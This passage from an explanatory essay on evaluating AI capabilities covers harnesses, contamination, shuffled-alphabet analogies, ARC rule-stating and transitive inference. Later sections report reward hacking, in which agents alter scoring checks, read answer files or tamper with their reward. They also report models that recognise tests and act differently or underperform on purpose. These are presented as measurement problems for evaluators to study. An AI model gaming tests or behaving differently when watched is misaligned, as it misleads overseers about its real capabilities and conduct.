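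The adapter seems to make comparisons with people fairer in one respect, because the human players could remember their thoughts between moves. With the adapter and maximum effort, Astra needed fewer actions than the median human player on 96% of levels. ARC Prize also tested Astra in a harness that let it write and run programs, but warned against comparing those results directly with the human ones, because the people had neither a code interpreter nor a scratch pad.

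### Help that goes too far

A harness can also supply the capability that the test is meant to measure. The Decoder reported in March 2026 that a hand-made harness had brought Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 to 97.1% on a game that the harness's makers knew. The model scored 0% on an unfamiliar game. The harness evidently contained somebody's knowledge of the first game, so the 97.1% is weak evidence of the model's own ability to learn.

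François Chollet, a co-founder of ARC Prize, rules out harnesses made for the benchmark or containing knowledge of its format, but accepts general settings available to every user of a provider's software. He acknowledges that providers with different settings may not compete on equal terms, but considers this acceptable if the settings and costs are clearly reported. The distinction is sensible, and evaluators can also test it by trying a harness on games its makers have never seen. If the harness only removes a demand, it should help about as much on those games as on the ones its makers knew.

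The format in which a game is presented may add another demand. In *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition*, Banwait (2026) gave Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro the opening level of one game as a grid of 4,096 numbers. The model used up its allowance of 200 to 300 actions without winning. Given a picture of the same grid, it won in 12 to 24 actions; a person needs about 10. This was a single trial, and Banwait was developing a system based on the idea that perception is the main obstacle, so the result is only an illustration. On the older ARC puzzles, which do not involve playing a game, models have done much better with numbers than with pictures. Evaluators therefore cannot assume which format is less demanding and should try both.

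### Whether to give machines human tests at all

*Position: Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead* (Sühr, Dorner and colleagues, 2026) draws a more radical conclusion from such difficulties. It compares giving a language model a human test to attaching a heart-rate monitor to a robot arm, where a reading of zero would not show that the robot is dead.

Psychologists calibrate a test on a particular population, for example English-speaking adults. They work out from that population's answers how strongly each question reflects the trait they want to measure:

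*X* = *α* + *λξ* + *ε*

*X* is the score on a question, *ξ* is the person's level of the trait, and *ε* is random error. The loading *λ* measures how strongly the score depends on the trait, and *α* is a constant. Scores are comparable between two groups only if the test has *measurement invariance*, meaning that members with the same level of the trait have the same distribution of scores whichever group they belong to. A task demand can violate this condition. If an awkward format lowers language models' scores by 20 points whatever their ability, *α* is 20 points lower for them than for people, and a model will score lower than a person with the same ability.

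Sühr and colleagues worry mostly about the opposite mistake of reading human traits into high or humanlike scores. Average human scores on a common personality test lie near the middle of its five-point scale. Some questions are scored in reverse, so a model that gives the same answer to every question also ends up near the middle and can seem to have a human personality. Sühr and colleagues want researchers to identify the traits that distinguish language models from one another and build tests for those.

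Chollet (2019) takes a middle position in *On the Measure of Intelligence*. He also opposes reusing human intelligence tests, because developers can study the tasks and program the solutions into a system, but he would apply psychologists' methods of designing tests to new tasks. ARC-AGI-3 follows this plan, with new games and a baseline from about 500 members of the public. Voudouris, Cheke and Schulz would adapt methods from animal research, where experimenters have long had to test subjects unlike those they know best. Mecattaf and colleagues did something similar when they gave language models a worked example to match the introductory video shown to children.

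The case against human tests is strongest for questionnaires and exams that produce a single score for a trait, and weaker for controlled experiments on one system. An evaluator who finds that Dreamer 3 reaches a ball in a shallow hole but not in a deep one is comparing two of the agent's own pass rates, so the test need not work the same way for children. It would need to if the evaluator claimed that the agent has less object permanence than a child. Evaluators who make that claim should match instructions, practice, memory aids and time limits as far as they can, and report what they could not match.

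Sühr and colleagues mention that people who evaluate models have an advantage over psychologists in that they can train every model on the test task beforehand, so that none fails because the format is new to it. But practice on the test itself makes a pass weaker evidence of the capability, so it is safer to train models on control tasks in the same format.

### A procedure for reading a failure

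When a system fails a test, an evaluator can look for the cause in four steps, starting with the cheapest explanations.

1. **Basic tasks.** Test the skills that the failed task requires, such as steering, recognising the reward or following the instructions. If the system lacks one of them, its failure says almost nothing about the capability. This was the trouble with the cup tests in the 2024 agent study, where the trained agents' scores were near zero even with the reward in view.
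2. **Controls.** Give the system tasks that match the failed one but do not require the capability. If it fails these too, some other demand is probably responsible, perhaps one that the basic tasks missed. If it passes them, the failure has to do with whatever separates the tests from the controls.
3. **Response format.** Keep the problem and change how the system receives it or answers. An evaluator might compare probabilities instead of asking a question, measure surprise instead of action, or let a model keep its reasoning between moves. Guessing must not explain the improvement, and a baseline system without the capability should not improve by as much.
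4. **A second task type.** Test the same capability in a different setting with different demands. Failures that persist are much harder to blame on one piece of apparatus, such as the dogs' container.

Dreamer 3, the trained agent that could not find hidden balls, scored low on the basic tasks, but testing it further was still useful. It passed most of the grid controls, so it had the skills that the grid task required, yet it failed nearly all the grid tests with hidden rewards. Its performance showed a similar but smaller drop on a second task type, the chick task.

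Nobody has taken the third step with this agent. Its algorithm learns to predict what will happen in the arena, so evaluators could check whether it predicts a ball at the bottom of the hole. If it did, the agent would have the information but fail to use it. If it did not, they could hide the ball for less time to find out whether the agent forgets.

After these checks, repeated failure can be strong evidence that the capability is missing. If each failure multiplies the odds that the system has the capability by about 0.22, as in the earlier example, three independent failures lower the probability from 50% to about 1%.

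Someone who thinks a system has a capability can always suggest another demand of the task that might explain its failures. To be worth pursuing, the suggestion should specify both the demand and a version of the task on which the system ought to do better. If the system fails that version too, the failure is evidence that it lacks the capability. The container explanation for the dogs' failures passed such a test.

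## Language models whose training data are unknown

When Voudouris and colleagues tested Dreamer 3 on hidden rewards, they knew that it had never trained on any, because they had chosen its training arenas. Evaluators of large language models usually can't find out whether a puzzle was in the training data, because companies train these models on much of the public internet and on other text that they seldom disclose.

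Training data that include the test items themselves cause *contamination*, which Mitchell says seems to happen rather often. A model can also piece together an answer from similar questions and answers in its training data, without the general ability that the test is meant to measure. Subbarao Kambhampati calls this *approximate retrieval*. Both raise *g*, the chance that a system without the capability passes anyway. Evaluators can estimate *g* for an arena by writing a heuristic agent, but they can't estimate it for a commercial language model by training a second copy without the puzzle in its training data.

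Suppose a model has memorised a share *c* of a published test and passes a share *k* of the remaining items. Its score is

score = *c* + (1 − *c*)*k*

A score of 70% could mean that the model memorised 40% of the items and solved half of the others, or that it memorised nothing and solved 70%. If evaluators write new items of the same difficulty and the model scores 50% on those, then *k*, the share it can solve without memorisation, is 50%, and *c*, the share of the original items it memorised, is (0.7 − 0.5)/(1 − 0.5), or 40%. The difficult part is making the new items equally hard, and much of the argument about such tests is over whether evaluators have succeeded.

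### Building novelty into the items

Evaluators can make an item new by changing a familiar convention and stating the new one in the question, for example by giving the alphabet in a different order. There are about 4 × 10²⁶ ways to order 26 letters, so a randomly chosen order is almost certainly absent from the training text. This also makes reliance on memory easier to detect, because a model that uses the ordinary alphabet gives a predictable wrong answer. But the model must also follow the new order and ignore the old one, and it may fail because of these extra demands.

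Evaluators can instead write new items and keep them private, or use material that appeared after the model's *training cutoff*, the date of its most recent training text. This adds no strange rule to the task, but it gives a weaker guarantee that the items are new to the model, since a new item may be an old one in different words. Once an item is public, it is of little use for testing later models. Testing a company's model over the internet also sends the items to the company's servers.

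A program can generate new variants for every test, so nobody has to reuse an item. But all the variants come from the same templates, and a developer can train a model on thousands of other variants from the same program. Some generated items are also faulty. *ConceptARC at Scale* (Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues, 2026) generated 1,600 grid puzzles. A manual check found inconsistent rules or ambiguous examples in 6.2% of the initial puzzles, which were then corrected.

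Evaluators who claim that an item is new should therefore say what is new about it. A puzzle may use a unique shuffled alphabet and still be of a very familiar kind.

Models can also do poorly on a novel task because it is difficult rather than because it is novel. *The Illusion of What If* (2026) asked six recent models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, to work out the long-term consequences of altered premises. All were far from perfect, and they did better on scientific and technical scenarios than on others. Tracing long chains of consequences is hard even from a true premise. Without matched questions about the actual world, such scores can't show how much the altered premises contributed to the errors.

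### Analogies in a shuffled alphabet

If *a b c d* changes to *a b c e*, most people say *i j k l* should change to *i j k m*. In 2023 the psychologists Taylor Webb, Keith Holyoak and Hongjing Lu gave puzzles like this to 57 students and to a late-2022 version of GPT-3. GPT-3 scored above the students' average on most types of problem. It also did well on a new task, digit matrices, which involves completing a three-by-three grid of numbers. The psychologists concluded that GPT-3 appeared to have acquired an ability to reason by analogy without any training aimed at these tasks.

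Hodel and West (2023), in *Response*, questioned whether the letter puzzles tested reasoning or recall of training data. They gave GPT-3 puzzles with a shuffled alphabet and with steps of two letters instead of one, and it did worse.

Lewis and Mitchell (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, ran a larger comparison of 263 people, GPT-3, and the June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. They moved 2, 5, 10 or 20 letters of the alphabet to new places, or replaced the letters with symbols such as % and &. Every model prompt included the alphabet to use, even if it was the ordinary one. Across all the alphabets, people solved 75% of the simplest puzzles, GPT-3 49%, GPT-4 45% and GPT-3.5 35%. People did about equally well with every alphabet, while the models' accuracy fell sharply on the altered ones, most of all with symbols. On the hardest puzzles,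 both people and models did badly with every alphabet, so those comparisons have a floor effect.

They altered the digit matrices in two ways, by moving the blank from its usual place at the bottom right and by replacing the digits with symbols:

| Digit matrices | People | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 71.5% | 81.3% | 81.0% |
| Blank in a random place | 77.1% | 48.0% | 47.7% |
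| Symbols instead of digits | 70.4% | 79.0% | 79.2% |

If the models had relied on familiar patterns of digits, replacing the digits with symbols should have lowered their performance, but it made almost no difference. The symbol version left out problems in which numbers increase or decrease, because symbols have no natural order. Moving the blank lowered performance far more. When asked where the blank was, GPT-4 answered correctly for all nine positions, so it could read the layout. But when the blank is at the end, a model can solve the puzzle by continuing the text, which is what language models are trained to do. The models may therefore have depended on that format rather than on memorised puzzles.

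Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2024) replied in *Evidence from counterfactual tasks supports emergent analogical reasoning in large language models* that the shuffled alphabets made the puzzles a test of counting. To find the letter two places after another in an unfamiliar order, a solver has to locate it precisely in a list. This makes counting what Hu and Frank call a task demand, and language models were known to count badly.

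Lewis and Mitchell had partly checked for this by asking the models which letter came before or after a given one in each new alphabet. Accuracy was generally high, but a puzzle can require several such steps. A model that gets each step right 90% of the time will get five in a row right only 59% of the time.

To test their explanation, Webb and colleagues let a January 2024 version of GPT-4 write and run code, which it mostly used to look up the positions of letters. Their published error counts imply that it solved 40 of 60 puzzles with steps of one letter and 30 of 60 with steps of two. It did about as well as the 196 people they tested and significantly better than GPT-4 without code. Hodel and West had published their puzzles before the model's training cutoff, but the model did equally well with a new alphabet, so memorised answers are unlikely to explain its performance.

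However, the two versions of GPT-4 differed in more than the ability to count. The version without code was prompted to give only the answer, while the version with code could work through the problem in writing, so some of the improvement may have come from the written reasoning. A third condition, with written reasoning but no code, would have separated the effect of the reasoning from the effect of the code.

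One detail does support the counting explanation. The version with code failed nine of ten puzzles that required extending a sequence by a step of two letters, and it used code to measure the step only in the one it solved.

The answer key also matters, because an example can fit more than one rule. If the example changes *x k l y w* to *x y l k w*, the intended rule is to sort the letters into the order of the new alphabet, but swapping the second and fourth letters also fits. Webb and colleagues found that 23 of the 50 errors made with code (46%) followed an alternative rule of this kind. The share was similar for the human errors in Lewis and Mitchell's data (39%). Marking such answers wrong is reasonable if the test is about finding the more abstract rule, but they are poor evidence that a solver cannot draw analogies at all.

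The results with code are good evidence against the idea that GPT-4 could only repeat analogies it had read. They support the original claim about GPT-3 less, because GPT-3 was tested without code, and counting does not explain the drop on the digit matrices. All the models in this dispute date from 2022 to early 2024, so the size of their drops is weak evidence about current models.

### Right answers and the intended rule

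In each puzzle of the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), the solver sees a few coloured grids before and after a change, infers the rule, and applies it to a new grid. ConceptARC is a simpler set in which each puzzle centres on one of 16 concepts, such as "inside and outside".

In *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning*, Beger, Yi and colleagues (2025) asked three models from 2025 to produce the new grid and state the rule in words. The models received each colour as a digit from 0 to 9. With access to programming tools, o3 got 75.6% of 480 grids right, Gemini 2.5 Pro 60.4% and Claude Sonnet 4 55.0%. People, who saw the colours, got 73% right.

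In one puzzle, the intended rule was to remove the top and bottom objects. Gemini proposed sorting the objects by size, breaking ties by the digit that represented their colour, and removing the first two. This rule fits all the examples but produced a wrong grid for the new input. The digits were supposed to be arbitrary labels, and people looking at the colours could not have used them.

According to Mitchell's summary, when models produced the right grid, they stated the intended rule about 70% of the time, compared with about 90% for people. The current version of the study reports that about 27% of the right answers from o3 and Gemini, and 19% of those from Claude, came with an unintended or incorrect rule. For people the figure was 7%, but another 19% of their right answers had a missing or unclear rule. If those answers are excluded, people gave the intended rule about 91% of the time.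 If they are all counted as unintended, the human figure rises to 26%, almost the same as o3's. It is unlikely that all of them were unintended, but the size of the gap is uncertain.

A stated rule might also differ from what the model did to produce its grid. This is less of a concern because Beger and colleagues found that the rule and the grid agreed in more than 90% of the cases they examined. But a model did not necessarily have one settled rule per puzzle. When the researchers ran a subset three times, the rules fell into the same category each time in only slightly more than half the cases.

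When the puzzles were shown as images instead of digits, o3 stated the intended rule for 40.0% of them but produced only 29.2% of the grids correctly, partly because the models misjudged the size of the grids. Accuracy therefore made o3 look worse at abstraction than its rules suggested, whereas with text it had made o3 look better. *PotARCin* (2026) goes beyond asking for a rule by testing models on five uses of each one, including producing the new grid. It also has 50 new handmade puzzles.

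Beger and colleagues also replaced the digits with symbols for GPT-5.2, which OpenAI released in December 2025. Averaged over two runs, its accuracy fell from 79% to 65% on the original ARC puzzles and from 23% to 15% on the harder ARC-AGI-2. They suspect that training on ARC puzzles had made the model rely on the digits. That is plausible, but symbols may also be harder for the model to read. Asking the model to copy a grid of symbols, or to name the symbol in a particular cell, would be a good control.

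Mondorf and colleagues tested eight openly available language models, five from 2025 and three from 2026, on puzzles they generated. There were 100 puzzles for each ConceptARC concept, with ten test grids per puzzle instead of the original three. The best model, Qwen3.5-27B from 2026, solved 63% of the grids. It solved at least one grid in 93% of the puzzles but all ten in only 23%.

If the model had either found each puzzle's rule and applied it without error or missed the rule completely, it would have solved all ten grids in about 63% of the puzzles. If it had solved each grid independently with the same probability, the figure would have been about 1%. It actually solved all ten in 23%, which suggests that it applied some rules reliably and others only partly. Occasional errors make this hard to judge, since a model that has found the rule and fills in each grid correctly 90% of the time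 gets all ten right only 35% of the time.

On average, the language models got 54% of the original ConceptARC grids right and 31% of the new ones. If the two sets were equally hard, the earlier formula would imply that the models had memorised about a third of the original grids. That estimate is probably too high, because some of the new puzzles seem harder. The new counting puzzles, for example, require the solver to draw the count as stripes across the grid, whereas the originals typically used separate bars.

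Mondorf and colleagues also examined the internal activity of Qwen3.5-27B. Puzzles that required the same operation, such as recolouring or moving an object, tended to produce similar activity, even when they looked different. This suggests that the model represents something more general than a puzzle's appearance, but they have not shown that it uses this information to find its answers.

### Bigger animals and random strings

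Transitive inference is the step from "A is bigger than B" and "B is bigger than C" to "A is bigger than C". Rane and colleagues tested it in GPT-4o, a model from 2024, by changing the material and then the way the model learned the order:

| Items | How the model learned the order | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Letters, in a very short list | Stated in the prompt | 100% |
| Animals in their true order of size | Stated in the prompt | 97% |
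| Random strings of characters | Stated in the prompt | 92% |
| Animals in the reverse order of size | Stated in the prompt | 78% |
| Unrelated words | Feedback on its choices | 40% |

The 97% is weak evidence of inference, because a model that learned the animals' sizes in training can answer without using the premises. Replacing the animal names with random strings removes that possibility. Each prompt contained seven items and stated six of the 21 possible comparisons. Even if the 92% includes those six and the model got them all right, it also got about 89% of the 15 it had to infer right.

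If a prompt states the premises in order from biggest to smallest, a model can also succeed by choosing whichever item appears first. Shuffling the premises would show whether it does so. The lower score for reversed animals, where the premises contradict the model's prior knowledge, suggests that this knowledge interfered with its use of the premises.

The last task comes from animal research. The model chose between two words and was told whether it was right. Word A was always the right choice over B, B over C, and so on through seven words. GPT-4o learned each pair within three to five trials. It then had to choose between words that it had never seen together, such as B and F, and did no better than chance.

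GPT-4o could usually use an order given in the prompt, but did not work one out from feedback. This conclusion fits the results better than Rane and colleagues' broader one, that the model lacks a general ability for transitive inference. The feedback did not include the fact that the words form an order, and the word that wins a pair need not beat every word further down the list. In rock-paper-scissors, rock beats scissors and scissors beats paper, but rock loses to paper. Evaluators could tell the model that the words form a ranking and repeat the test. If it then succeeded, its earlier failure would have come from not assuming an order rather than from being unable to reason with one.

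### Passing by exploiting the scorer

Current language models often act as agents that write programs and operate a computer, which may let them interfere with their own tests. If a scorer runs a set of checks on an agent's program, the agent might alter the checks, find the answers in a file, or write a program that works only on the inputs being checked. This is *reward hacking*, getting the reward without doing the task it was meant to encourage.

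In June 2026 METR, an organisation that measures what AI agents can do, estimated the *time horizon* of GPT-5.6 Sol, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. The estimate was 11.3 hours, about 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how METR counted the model's cheating. METR did not consider any of these figures robust.

The pass rate depends on how the evaluator counts cheating. In an invented example, an agent attempts 100 tasks. It cheats on 30, and of the rest it passes 40 and fails 30. Its pass rate is 40% if cheating counts as failure, 57% (40 of 70) if the evaluator drops those tasks, and 70% if cheating counts as success. None of these is necessarily the rate the agent would have achieved if it had been unable to cheat. Dropping the tasks assumes that they were no harder than the others, but an agent may cheat mainly when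 it is stuck.

The most useful control is to repeat the task with a scorer that the agent cannot access or predict. Evaluators can also read the record of what the agent did. Both methods can miss a loophole that nobody has thought of. Finding a loophole takes skill, so cheating can be evidence of a capability other than the one being tested.

*Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 19 studies of models available up to mid-2025 and rated the evidence for reward hacking as supportive but limited. Two studies found reward hacking, and in some cases models went from simple gaming to tampering directly with their reward. However, the rates were low, and it was unclear whether this would happen in natural conditions. METR's range of estimates suggests that, a year later, cheating could seriously distort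 a measurement of ordinary work.

### When a model recognises a test

A test is also misleading if the model recognises that it is being tested and behaves differently as a result. The model might recognise a test from a familiar benchmark format, an implausibly tidy problem or an invented company name. It might then work harder or follow rules more carefully than it would in ordinary use, or deliberately do worse. It could therefore pass because it was being tested, or fail despite having the capability.

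Evaluators can treat the signs of a test like any other confound and vary them while keeping the task the same. Suppose a model stays within its permissions in 95% of runs that look like tests and 70% of runs that look like ordinary work. If nothing else differs, the signs of testing account for the 25-point gap. If the rates are equal, the evaluator learns less, because the model may have recognised both versions as tests or neither. Asking the model whether it thinks it is being tested can help, but the question suggests a test, and the answer may not describe what influenced its behaviour.

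Uuk and colleagues rated the evidence on *situational awareness*, a model's knowledge of itself and its circumstances, as slightly negative. The study with the best methods found evidence against it. Two others found evidence for it but could not separate self-knowledge from memorised text. For example, a model may correctly name its developer because that fact was in its training data, even if it cannot work out what situation it is in. More generous scoring of the studies could have made the rating slightly positive. The rating covers no model released after mid-2025, so it is weak reassurance about current systems.

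### If training covers nearly everything

For everyday work, it may matter little whether a language model has general abilities or relies on similar examples from its training. If that training covers nearly everything people will ask, the two kinds of model will be about equally useful.

Mondorf and colleagues show how much coverage can raise a score. They trained VARC, an image network with only 18 million parameters, on their 1,600 puzzles. It got 17.6% of the test grids right with three examples per puzzle and 77.4% with 24. The second score was higher than that of every language model they tested, including some with billions of parameters. VARC would be the best choice for someone who needed to solve only those puzzles. But it learns a separate code for each puzzle from its examples, so it could not attempt another puzzle without more training.

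Broad training data can also lead to a more general ability. Rane and colleagues describe an experiment in which pigeons had to match pictures. Pigeons trained on 24 pictures memorised what to do for each, while those trained on up to 768 learned a general matching rule. Something similar may happen in language models. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra solved nearly all the unfamiliar games in ARC-AGI-3 when software preserved its reasoning between moves. Memory of those games is a poor explanation for this result, but training on many similar games could have helped, and outsiders cannot check how much of that training the model had.

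The objection is strongest when evaluators look only at average performance. Suppose that training covers 99% of requests and that two models both answer 95% of those correctly. On the remaining 1%, one model has the general ability and gets 85% right, while the other gets 10%. Their overall scores are 94.9% and 94.2%, a difference that few users would notice. But in a million requests, training doesn't cover 10,000, and the first model fails on 1,500 of these while the second fails on 9,000. These failures may also cluster where they matter most, such as in original research or an unprecedented emergency.

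Long tasks make the difference larger. If each step has a 99% chance of being covered by the training data, and the steps are independent, a task of 100 steps has a 37% chance of being covered throughout. An agent that works alone for days will therefore often meet something new, even if almost every request people type into a chatbot is familiar.

The 99% figure is invented, and nobody outside the companies can measure the real one. A company could estimate it by comparing a sample of requests with its training data, but it would first have to decide how similar a request must be to a training problem to count as covered.
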